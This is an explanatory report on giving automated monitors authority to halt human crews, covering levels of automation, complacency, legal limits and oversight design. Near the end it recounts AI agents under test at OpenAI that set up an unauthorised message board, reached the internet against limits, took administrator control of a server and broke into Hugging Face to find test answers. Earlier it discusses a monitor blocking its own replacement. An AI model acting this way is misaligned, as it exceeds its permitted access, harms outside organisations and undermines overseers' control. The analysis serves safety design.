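*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. It dealt with remotely operated underwater vehicles, but researchers have since applied the levels to aircraft, reactors and cars. The table applies Sheridan's simplified 1992 version to stopping the plant in the control-room example.

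| Level | What the computer does | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The crew decides alone whether to stop |
| 2–3 | Lists the options, or narrows them to a few | The screen shows stopping as one option |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends stopping |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | The plant stops if the supervisor agrees |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it in a set time | The plant stops in 60 seconds unless the supervisor cancels |
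| 7 | Acts, then tells people | The plant stops and an announcement follows |
| 8–9 | Acts, and tells people only if they ask (8) or if its program calls for it (9) | The plant stops, perhaps without explanation |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores people | The plant stops and nobody can intervene |

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, treats the person as the final authority only up to level 5 of automation. A machine therefore gains the authority to halt operations at level 6, where it acts unless a person objects. The F-16's ground-collision system works at that level.

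A monitor doesn't need the same level of automation for everything it does. A US National Research Council committee on air traffic control favoured heavy automation for collecting and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep making most of the decisions. Similarly, a team monitor's software could analyse the crew's checking all night, while a person decides what to do about the results.

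### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Halting a plant with a leaking tank usually makes it safer, but halting a surgeon who has just opened an artery does not make the patient safer. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. Power grid operators can't simply stop working, because supply has to match demand every second.

Designers can limit much of this risk by defining a different stop for each phase of the work, as airlines do for take-off. Before each flight, pilots work out a decision speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, they brake. Above V1 they may no longer have room to stop, so they take off and make an emergency landing. Some alarms also depend on the phase of flight. Inagaki describes aircraft in which the bell for an engine fire stays silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, or until about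 25 seconds after V1.

The next table extends the idea to other work. The entries for surgery and the grid are illustrations, not rules from either profession.

| Work | When a full stop is safe | When it is not | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Below V1 | Above V1 | Continue, then land |
| Surgery | Before the first incision | While a major blood vessel is open | A second surgeon joins, and the team pauses once it has controlled the bleeding |
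| Power grid | Before a planned switching operation | While operators are correcting an imbalance | Another control room takes over |

Sometimes engineers have to build the safe state first. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* gives the example of space hardware that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions on board. This works because the designers gave the hardware a state in which it can wait for help.

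If an operation has no safe state to stop in, a machine that halts may leave people with a problem they are badly placed to solve. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe how ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off, and the crew had to keep flying without it. A flurry of warnings confused them, and their responses stalled the aircraft, which crashed.

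Rules for each phase help only if the monitor can identify the current phase, which may be unclear in an emergency. They also give no protection during steps that nobody can interrupt, when complacency may be most dangerous. The monitor should therefore check the crew just before such a step, for example before a surgeon opens an artery, while stopping still does little harm.

### Inagaki's case for letting the machine decide

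A pilot whose engine fails near V1, the takeoff decision speed, has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and start to brake. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert to model whether the pilot or the computer should make that decision. In the model, the alert may be false, the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, and the loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances.

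He found that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1. When it is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed, the computer should decide. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation. Always leaving the decision to the pilot, or always to the computer, would lead to higher expected losses.

An alternative is to make the pilot's decision easier. Cockpit displays show "Engine failure", which the pilot must interpret under pressure as "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. But when he, Takae and Moray tested better displays, decisions were less accurate than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

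Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, made a similar argument about cars. Suppose the car in front brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing. Let *s* be the chance that the computer recognises the danger, *b* the chance that it recognises the driver's failure to brake, and *h* the chance that the driver responds to a warning in time. A warning prevents the accident with probability

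s × b × h,

while automatic braking prevents it with probability

s × b.

If *s* and *b* are both 0.9 and *h* is 0.8, the warning works 65 per cent of the time and automatic braking 81 per cent. Automatic braking can never do worse by this measure, because it doesn't depend on the driver. But the computer will also sometimes detect danger where there is none. These false alarms are equally common in both designs, but needless braking may cause a collision from behind, while a needless warning only annoys the driver.

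The control-room crew has far more time than the pilot or the driver, so *h* should be higher and the case for skipping the warning weaker. In the earlier example, a halt saved an expected 7,700 dollars compared with doing nothing. If the crew responds to a prompt four times in five, and responding works as well as halting, the halt saves only about 1,500 dollars more than the prompt. Inagaki's argument therefore supports machine authority when people have seconds to act, but gives it little support when they have an hour.

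Whether people accept a machine's intervention also depends on what it takes over. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept a system that blocked an unsafe lane change, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that forbids what they want to do. A crew that wants to keep working would probably see a halt as the machine forbidding them to. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might resist one that does even more.

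Inagaki and Sheridan also discuss a softer design, in which the steering wheel becomes stiffer but a determined driver can still turn it. A control-room monitor could similarly make continuing slightly harder, for example by requiring a written reason and a colleague's signature before the next irreversible step.

### Relying on the monitor

People may check less because they know the monitor is there. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who trusted their assistance systems ignored warnings, reacted more slowly in emergencies or took risks they would otherwise have avoided. In another study, drivers who first used a highly capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Knowing that they should stay alert does little to prevent this. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software and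 wrote that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

These are studies of machines that do the driving, not of machines that watch a crew, so they show only that the risk is plausible. The earlier calculation of how often an operator should look at the level gauge suggests how large it could be. With no monitor, the best interval was one hour, and the expected loss from leaks was 1 unit an hour. Suppose a monitor now prevents a share *d* of the losses from leaks. The best interval becomes

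T = 1/√(1 − d) hours.

If the monitor prevents 75 per cent of losses, the operator should look every two hours. The loss from leaks then falls to 0.5 units an hour, compared with 0.25 if she kept looking every hour. She gives up part of the safety gain to make time for other work, which is reasonable. But if she wrongly believes that the monitor prevents 99 per cent, she will look every ten hours, and the loss from leaks will rise to 2.5 units an hour, which is worse than having no monitor.

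The employer can tell the crew how often the monitor misses things, but the crew's experience will tend to contradict that warning if they never see the monitor fail. In the founding experiment on automation complacency, people watched more carefully when the automation's reliability varied. An employer could therefore plant faults and occasionally have the monitor ignore them, so that the crew regularly finds something the monitor missed. *Level of automation effects* offers another approach.

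*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved in the work. Another method is to plant faults for the crew to find. Neither fully solves the problem of complacency, because a crew can learn to expect planted faults and still relax about everything else.

### Sharing the team's blind spots

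A monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the crew. Suppose the crew and the monitor each miss one fault in five. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss one fault in 25. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will miss about one in seven. A monitor built on the same language model as the crew's assistant could easily have errors this correlated with the crew's, since the monitor and the assistant would tend to rate the same wrong explanation as likely.

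The overlap also undermines part of Inagaki and Sheridan's calculation. They multiplied *s* by *b*, assuming that the computer's errors about the situation are independent of its errors about the driver. If one model assesses both, a single error can make both assessments wrong. For example, a model that wrongly classifies the level gauge as faulty will miss a leak and will also fail to flag an operator who ignores the gauge.

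Dietterich proposed building AI systems from ensembles of diverse models, so that the others may not share a critical error in one. The principle is sound, but models from different companies may still have been trained on much of the same text. Giving the monitor separate evidence is probably a better safeguard than using a different model. For example, a monitor with its own level sensor can detect a false console reading that misleads both the crew and an assistant.

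An employer can measure the overlap by planting faults, as it can between two engineers, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. The overlap remains unknown for faults that nobody has imagined, which high-reliability organisations worry about most.

### Halts that someone wants

Giving a machine authority to stop a plant gives the same power to anyone who can fool it. An intruder could feed it old camera footage of an empty chair. An operator in a dispute with management could turn away from the console until the alarm went off. People can also try to prevent the machine from raising an alarm, and a manager who is behind schedule has a strong reason to.

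Requiring two unrelated signals before a disruptive halt makes an attack harder, because the intruder has to forge both, but the monitor also misses more real problems, as in the earlier calculation for paired signals. Starting with a mild response, such as a phone call, also helps, because a forged signal then achieves very little and the person who answers may discover the forgery.

The employer could also limit the number of halts, say to three ten-minute pauses a shift, which caps the lost time at half an hour. But an intruder could trigger all three pauses and then begin the real attack, when the monitor could no longer intervene. After the third pause, alarms should therefore go to someone outside the control room who can still order a stop. No arrangement protects the plant from an insider who knows the thresholds and stays just below them.

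### Decisions that nobody made

At level 6, the plant stops unless the supervisor objects within 60 seconds. The supervisor can then blame the machine for the stop, and the manufacturer can blame the supervisor for not objecting. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when an autonomous system directly causes harm. Authority to halt complicates this question because both stopping and failing to stop can harm people.

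Requiring a person to approve a halt does not ensure that the person really makes the decision. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice misidentified coalition aircraft as enemies, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the Patriot incidents that year, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and a person did. The crews had learned to react quickly and trust the machine, so they made the decision in name only. A supervisor who approves every recommended halt would be in much the same position.

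People may also believe a machine's accusation too readily. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. Managers believed there had been mass theft, despite considerable evidence that the system was faulty. An operator labelled complacent by a monitor could have similar trouble proving otherwise.

To reduce the confusion, an employer can name the person responsible for each kind of halt in advance, and record what that person knew and how much time they had. The National Academies cite five conditions for meaningful human control, from work by Boardman and Butcher for NATO: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, enough time to do so, an adequate understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. It would be unfair to blame the person for a halt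 if any of these was missing. Inagaki and Sheridan make the same point about operators who had almost no time. The conditions don't determine who should be held responsible for a harm that neither the employer nor the manufacturer could have foreseen.

### The power to set the threshold

Someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the monitor acts. Inagaki and Sheridan note that almost no single threshold can satisfy all drivers, because they differ in skill and in how they judge risk. They also observe that engineers tend to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers. In a plant, a lower threshold reduces the danger to the crew and the neighbours but means more lost production for the owner, so the choice is partly about who bears the harm.

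Whoever sets the threshold for halting can influence the operation without giving an order. A production manager could raise it before a deadline, or a safety department could lower it to win an argument about staffing. Requiring signatures from two departments, a delay before any change takes effect and a permanent record would make such changes slower and easier to spot, but two departments that wanted the same change could still make it.

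The system could also gain power if it were allowed to halt the work of the people who oversee it. Suppose engineers decide to replace the monitor after a series of false halts. Their confidence that it is wrong, and their impatience with its warnings, could resemble over-confidence or hubris. The monitor could then halt their work and prevent its own replacement, even if nobody had designed it to protect itself. It should therefore have no authority to halt audits, updates, changes to its settings or its own shutdown, and people should be able to disconnect it with a switch it cannot control.

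That boundary is hard to draw when the same people run the plant and review the monitor. A badly timed halt in the control room could keep the supervisor from the meeting about the monitor's future. The employer can reduce this risk by giving the review to people whose work the monitor cannot stop.

### A graded response

Most of these risks grow as the intervention becomes more forceful, so a graded response makes sense for safety as well as economic reasons. The following table shows one possible design for the control room. The duty manager works outside the crew and has no production target for the shift.

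| Step | What happens | Who can override | Who restarts | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private prompt | One operator sees a message, such as "Gauge not compared since 02:10" | The operator | Nothing has stopped | The evidence and the operator's reply |
| Question to the team | Each member writes a diagnosis before discussing it | The supervisor can postpone it once | Nothing has stopped | Each answer, and any postponement |
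| Second reviewer | A rested colleague from another crew checks the evidence | The duty manager | Nothing has stopped | What the reviewer saw and concluded |
| Slowdown | The crew takes no new irreversible steps | The supervisor, with a written reason and a second signature | The supervisor, once the reviewer agrees | The reason, the signatures and the steps delayed |
| Timed pause | Work waits in a safe state for ten minutes | The supervisor, during a 60-second countdown | The crew, unless the duty manager extends the pause | Who saw the countdown and what they did |
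| Full stop | Work moves to the safe state for that phase | The duty manager, who has two minutes to veto it | The duty manager | The evidence, the decision and the condition of the plant |

The prompt, question and review leave the decision with people. The slowdown makes continuing harder, much like the stiffer steering wheel. Only the pause and the full stop reach level 6. The duty manager holds the veto over the full stop, so it doesn't depend on a crew that may be impaired. During any halt, the crew must still be able to cool the plant, isolate a leak or take other protective action.

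Each step should also be triggered only by certain kinds of evidence. A supervisor's confident speech might justify asking the team a question, but the studies of hubris in speech are too weak to justify anything stronger. Missed planted errors could justify adding a second reviewer. An operator who doesn't respond, or an independent sensor that shows the tank emptying, could justify a pause.

The monitor shouldn't switch rapidly between steps. Inagaki describes experiments in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed worse when the cycles were very short. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, warns that badly managed transitions can be catastrophic in high-stakes work. A simple precaution is to set a higher score for entering a step than for leaving it. For example, a slowdown could begin when the score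 passes 0.8 and end only when it falls below 0.5. Some slowdowns will then last longer than necessary.

Tesla adopted a graded response in December 2023, when it recalled two million cars to change their automatic steering. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers switched the feature on. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to it. According to Kahn and colleagues, the effect of these changes was unclear, and in April 2024 the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

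Tesla's last step disables the automation but lets the driver continue the journey. An employer could counter automation complacency the same way, by switching off the diagnostic software for an hour so that the crew has to read the gauges. That treats the problem directly and costs much less than stopping the plant. But the monitor should do it only on a quiet night, because the crew of Flight 447 lost their automation when they needed it most.

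### Who should have the final word?

The strongest argument for giving a machine this authority is that impaired people are poor judges of their own impairment. Inagaki cites an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur in which people who became tired while doing several tasks at once were less likely to switch on automation that could have helped them. The engineer William Rouse argued more generally that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the job without it. An aid that waits for instructions may therefore wait longest when people most need it, and the problem is even harder when the supervisor has hubris.

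Other experiments favour leaving the choice with people. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that participants managed resources more efficiently if they decided for themselves when to use automation. Inagaki concludes from the mixed results that nobody should assume, without careful analysis, that people must always have the final authority. None of the experiments involved a machine that stopped a whole team because of the team's state of mind.

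The main argument for leaving the decision to people is that a halt involves values and context as well as detection. If the plant supplies a hospital during a heatwave, someone has to weigh the danger from the tank against the danger to the patients. Better sensors can improve the estimates of those dangers, but they can't determine how much risk the neighbours should bear for the patients' sake. The National Academies report that researchers generally agree a person should be in charge of a team that includes AI. People are legally and morally accountable for what they do, and they work better when they stay engaged.

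A monitor that nobody can overrule has no outside check on its errors. Dietterich wanted AI systems to monitor their own behaviour as well as the team's. That could catch some faults, but the flaw that leads a system to misjudge a crew may also affect how it assesses itself.

A rule that always favoured either the crew or the machine would have prevented only one of two military failures. The Navy trained its crews to rely on human judgement. Kahn and colleagues report that aboard the Vincennes, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The Army encouraged its Patriot crews to trust their system, and the second failure happened because the system was wrong.

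Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority. Airbus sets hard limits that stop pilots from overstressing the aircraft or losing control of it, while Boeing warns pilots but lets them exceed the limits. Both companies have good safety records, so we can't tell from those which approach is better. But Airbus's record shows that hard limits can be acceptable when engineers can define them in physical terms, such as speed or the load on a wing, and nobody has defined a comparable limit for groupthink.

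Whatever the rule, people must know how to use their override. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. He knew the mode was on, but instead of following the procedure for cancelling it, he tried to force the aircraft down. The autopilot countered each push with a stronger climb command, and the aircraft crashed. The pilot might have been better off if either he or the computer had clearly been in control.

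### Letting only outsiders lift the halt

One compromise is to let the machine start a halt but allow only people outside the team to end it. A tired or over-confident crew then can't override the halt, but a human still decides when it ends. This also answers the question Dietterich left open about a leader who delegates the power to halt. The leader could withdraw that power between shifts, but not during a halt.

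When an outsider reviews the machine's halts, the cost of a false halt depends on how quickly that person responds. If a stop costs 500 dollars a minute, a false halt costs 2,500 dollars when a duty manager reviews it within five minutes, and 60,000 dollars when the manager takes two hours. At a remote site, or in an operation that needs specialist knowledge, there may be no suitable reviewer awake.

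An outsider such as the duty manager also knows less about the night's events, and would have to ask the crew about details like the phone call that made the operator turn away from her console. But the halt achieves nothing if the manager simply accepts the crew's account, and if she simply accepts the monitor's, she is approving what the screen shows, as the Patriot operators did. She needs evidence that comes from neither the crew nor the monitor, such as a direct reading of the tank, and equal authority to restart work or keep it stopped.

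For the outsider who can lift a halt, independence matters as much as location. A regional manager who loses a bonus when production stops has the same reasons to continue as the team. An expert who trained on the same simulator may miss the same problems. If the halt was for suspected over-confidence, the outsider needs authority over the supervisor. If it was because the team members were suspected of all judging alike, she needs different training or instruments from theirs. If an operator fell asleep, none of this is necessary, and the crew could reasonably restart work as soon as a rested colleague takes over.

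Finally, the crew needs an emergency exception in case waiting becomes more dangerous than continuing. A supervisor who wants to ignore the monitor could claim an emergency whenever it halts work. Requiring a colleague to agree would restrain one stubborn supervisor, but not a crew with groupthink. An automatic review of every use would discourage false claims, but it would happen only after work had resumed. The employer therefore has to accept either that crews will sometimes override a justified halt, or that a mistaken halt will sometimes prevent a crew from responding to a real emergency.

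## What does monitoring do to the people watched, and what does the law allow?

People who work under a monitor every night will react to it even if it never raises an alarm. Some will find it stressful or insulting, and some will work out what it measures and change their behaviour to suit. The stress is a harm to weigh against any accidents the monitor prevents, and the changes in behaviour can make its readings worthless. Parts of the proposal may also be illegal in the European Union.

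### Stress, satisfaction and performance

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 independent samples in studies from 1986 to 2022. Some studies compared people who worked with and without electronic monitoring. Others asked workers how closely their employer monitored them and correlated the answers with other measures.

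| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half its workforce, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that the average monitored worker was more stressed than about 59 per cent of unmonitored workers, compared with 50 per cent if monitoring had no effect. But employers usually justify monitoring by its effect on performance, and on average there was none.

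Monitoring was correlated with more counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting an employer's resources, working less than agreed and humiliating colleagues, although it is supposed to reduce such behaviour. Workers may retaliate against an employer who seems to distrust them, or employers with more rule-breaking may install more monitoring. Correlations alone don't show which explanation is right.

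The true correlation with stress also varied widely around its average, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 between studies, so monitoring probably reduced stress in some workplaces and raised it considerably in others. Feedback may explain part of this variation. The correlation was 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 where it didn't, and job satisfaction was lower with feedback. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too, but the finding matters for the graded response described earlier, because its mildest step, a private prompt, is a form of feedback.

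The studies usually measured performance by things like typing speed or ratings of call-centre agents, and half of them date from 2009 or earlier. They don't show whether a monitor would prevent an accident in a control room. Laboratory studies found no link between monitoring and stress, but field studies found a correlation of 0.16, so a short trial with volunteers would probably underestimate the effect on a permanent crew.

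Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

There is less research on monitoring by AI. In experiments published in 2024, the psychologists Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek asked people to think up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI system watched and told them to try harder. People who believed that an AI was watching complained more and produced fewer ideas. In a further experiment, people saw the AI as less of a threat to their autonomy when its purpose was to help them improve than when it was to evaluate them. A monitor that can halt a shift would be hard to present as a tool for helping people improve.

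### Learning to look careful

Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed tracking review times and planting errors, concede that these methods are workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also concede that Goodhart's law applies, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have a reason to aim for it. They leave open how best to use the methods given these drawbacks.

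Suppose that a monitor uses short review times to flag hasty approvals, and that 100 of every 1,000 reviews come from people who have stopped evaluating what they approve. The monitor flags 80 of these careless reviews and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so 47 per cent of its alarms are correct. Then half of the careless reviewers it was catching learn to leave the page open for a few minutes before clicking "approve". The monitor now flags only 40 of the careless reviews, and 31 per cent of its alarms are correct. Careful reviewers who are tired of false alarms will learn the same trick, and the work will slow down without being checked any better.

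A team can evade a groupthink detector by agreeing in advance who will object, or by settling its real disagreements privately before the meeting. Private arguments do more harm than staged objections, because accident investigators also need a written record of the team's doubts. If engineers stop writing down their doubts because software is scoring their messages, the plant loses safety information it had before it installed the monitor.

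Planted errors are harder to game, because the surest way to pass the test is to find the error. But reviewers can still learn what planted errors tend to look like, or warn the next shift about them.

### What airlines do with flight data

The usual reply to these worries is that an employer can keep the data away from managers, pool it by team and use it only for safety. Airlines have done something similar for decades. Recorders on each aircraft log data such as its speed, height and control positions, and software searches the logs for events such as an approach that was too fast. In a typical American programme, analysts see the events without the pilots' names. Only a gatekeeper, often a pilot chosen by the union, can find out who was flying and call them to ask what happened. A 2001 federal rule bars the aviation regulator from using data from approved programmes to penalise airlines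 or pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

Protection against the regulator has been stronger than protection against courts and employers, judging by a sister programme in which pilots report their own mistakes. An employer's promise doesn't bind a court. In a case over a crash near Cali, Colombia, a court granted such reports a limited legal privilege, but after a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal court refused to recognise one when the airline tried to keep them out of the lawsuits that followed. In 2008 American Airlines' reporting programme lapsed for a time after the company and its pilots' union failed to agree on terms, including those on discipline. Pilots have mostly continued to take part, so the protections seem good enough to sustain trust.

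The anonymity of the airline model would be difficult to copy in a control room. An airline can hide one pilot among thousands of flights, but a night crew has four people. If one operator replaces another and the crew's average score falls from 80 to 65 while the others' scores stay the same, anyone can work out that the newcomer scores 60 points less than her predecessor.

Giving a monitor the authority to halt work also makes confidentiality harder to protect. Flight-data programmes analyse flights only after they have landed, so the airline can keep names from managers. A full stop is public, and the duty manager has to know the reason for it before deciding whether to lift it. An employer can therefore promise confidentiality for a monitor that studies how checking changes over months, but can't fully keep that promise for one that stops the shift.

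### When does a state of mind count as an emotion?

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a monitor built only for warships like the Vincennes.

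Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists examples of emotions, including anger, satisfaction and contempt. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers as an example. Complacency and over-confidence appear on neither list. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, interpret emotion broadly and warn employers not to get round the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. But they limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which covers faces, voices, gestures, eye movements, heartbeats, brain waves and the way a person types. The ban therefore does not apply to an AI system that infers emotion only from the content of written text.

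How the law treats a monitor therefore depends as much on the evidence it uses as on the state it looks for. The guidelines don't bind courts, and their examples don't include complacency or over-confidence, so several entries in the table are inferences.

| What the monitor does | Likely position under Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|
| Detects fatigue from eyelids or brain waves | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
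| Records that an operator has not looked at a gauge | Outside the ban, if it infers nothing about her feelings |
| Infers boredom from a face or heartbeat | Inside the ban, unless poor concentration poses a specific danger |
| Detects complacency from missed planted errors | Outside the ban, because it uses no biometric data |
| Scores over-confidence from forecasts and results | Outside the ban, for the same reason |
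| Infers over-confidence or contempt from a voice | Probably inside the ban, unless the safety exception applies |
| Infers a team's emotional tone from video calls | Inside the ban, as in one of the Commission's own examples |
| Looks for groupthink in written messages | Outside the ban |

The ban happens to fall mostly on the methods with the weakest evidence. Planted errors and scored forecasts, which are among the better measures of checking and over-confidence, need no biometric data. Hubris is a harder case because its definition includes contempt for advice. A monitor that detected contempt in the supervisor's voice would be inferring an emotion that the recital names, but it could count the warnings he wrongly overruled without inferring any emotion.

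Measuring attention is a borderline case. The guidelines allow a school to track where students look during an online exam, but not to use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. At work, an employer may not use AI to measure boredom or anxiety unless stress or a lack of concentration would pose a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machines or handles dangerous chemicals. A control room could plausibly meet that condition. Even then, the employer may not use the data to assess the operator's performance, just as airlines promise not to use flight data that way.

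The European Commission reads the safety exception narrowly, so calling a system a safety measure is not enough. The exception covers threats to life and health but not to property. The 100-million-dollar loss in the earlier example would not count unless people might also be hurt. The use must also be strictly necessary and limited in duration and scale, and the employer must consider whether something less intrusive would do the same job. A fixed rota or a second level sensor often might. These limits fit badly with Dietterich's proposal that the AI watch the team continuously.

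### Rules for systems that monitor workers

A monitor that the ban does not cover may still be a high-risk system, which the Act permits under strict conditions. A monitor for a power-plant crew could fit three of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, because it monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, may recognise emotions, and may be a safety component in the supply of electricity. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt unless they profile people. The legal definition of profiling includes using personal data to analyse someone's performance at work, reliability or behaviour, so a monitor that scores individual operators would almost certainly be profiling them.

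*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. A monitor with the authority to halt operations could meet both tests, because its purpose is to prevent accidents and a badly timed halt could cause one.

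The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. Once the rules apply, an employer will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the amendments neither suspended nor deferred the existing prohibitions, which are in Article 5, so an employer who reads boredom from operators' faces without a safety reason is breaking the law now.

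### Article 14 is about people stopping machines

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state with a button or similar procedure, and to stay aware of their own automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

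The text of Article 14 doesn't imply a duty to install a monitor that detects automation bias, or a ban on machines stopping people. Training and a well-designed screen could make overseers aware of the bias without anyone watching them. The article governs what people can do to an AI system and leaves open what that system may do to the operation it protects.

Article 14 does restrict the design of a high-risk monitor, because people must be able to oversee the monitor itself. A halt that nobody could reverse, the top level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, would be very hard to reconcile with the article. A halt that only the duty manager can lift is easier to defend, since the article does not require the overseer to be a crew member. But Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have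 no means of doing so.

### Decisions about one worker

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies alongside the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, for example where a law authorises the decision, come with safeguards such as the right to have a person review it.

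Sending the second operator home without pay because her complacency score is too high is probably a decision of this kind, while a ten-minute pause for the whole plant probably isn't. Sending her home may still count even if a manager signs whatever the monitor recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, and the same reasoning could apply to a complacency score.

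Heartbeats and brain waves are likely to count as health data when an employer uses them to judge someone's condition, and the GDPR protects such data more strictly. The operator's consent would be a weak basis for collecting them, because European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely when they might lose their job for refusing.

American law takes nearly the opposite approach to consent. The United States has no federal ban comparable to Article 5(1)(f), and the rules vary by state. Illinois has one of the country's strictest biometric laws. A company there must get a written release before it collects identifiers such as voiceprints or scans of face geometry. But the law expressly allows an employer to make signing the release a condition of employment, so an operator who objects to a camera that scans her face may have to accept it or lose her job.

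## Who can stop work at an AI company, and could an AI system be one of them?

AI companies already have some of what Dietterich's monitor would need, because software watches their experiments around the clock. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published accounts of when their staff had stopped work and when they had let it continue. Some of the AI agents the two companies were testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

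### Three weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the test answers. OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline in August.

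The first signs came in late May, well before the attack, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the software store that held the message board. Another alert followed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the store. They took it offline, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

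Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. By the end of 20 July, staff had connected the two events and stopped the tests, more than three weeks after on-call staff had decided to let them run.

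Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Neither attributes complacency or over-confidence to the staff, and the published facts fit other explanations. The responders in June may not have known what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI also says the leaders of incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It adds that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it can take several specialist teams.

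A monitor assessing the on-call staff on 27 June would have had only one short decision to go on, too little to establish any of Dietterich's states. What was happening in the test was much clearer. A rule to stop any test in which agents had set up an unauthorised channel would have stopped this one, whether or not the responders were in any of those states.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

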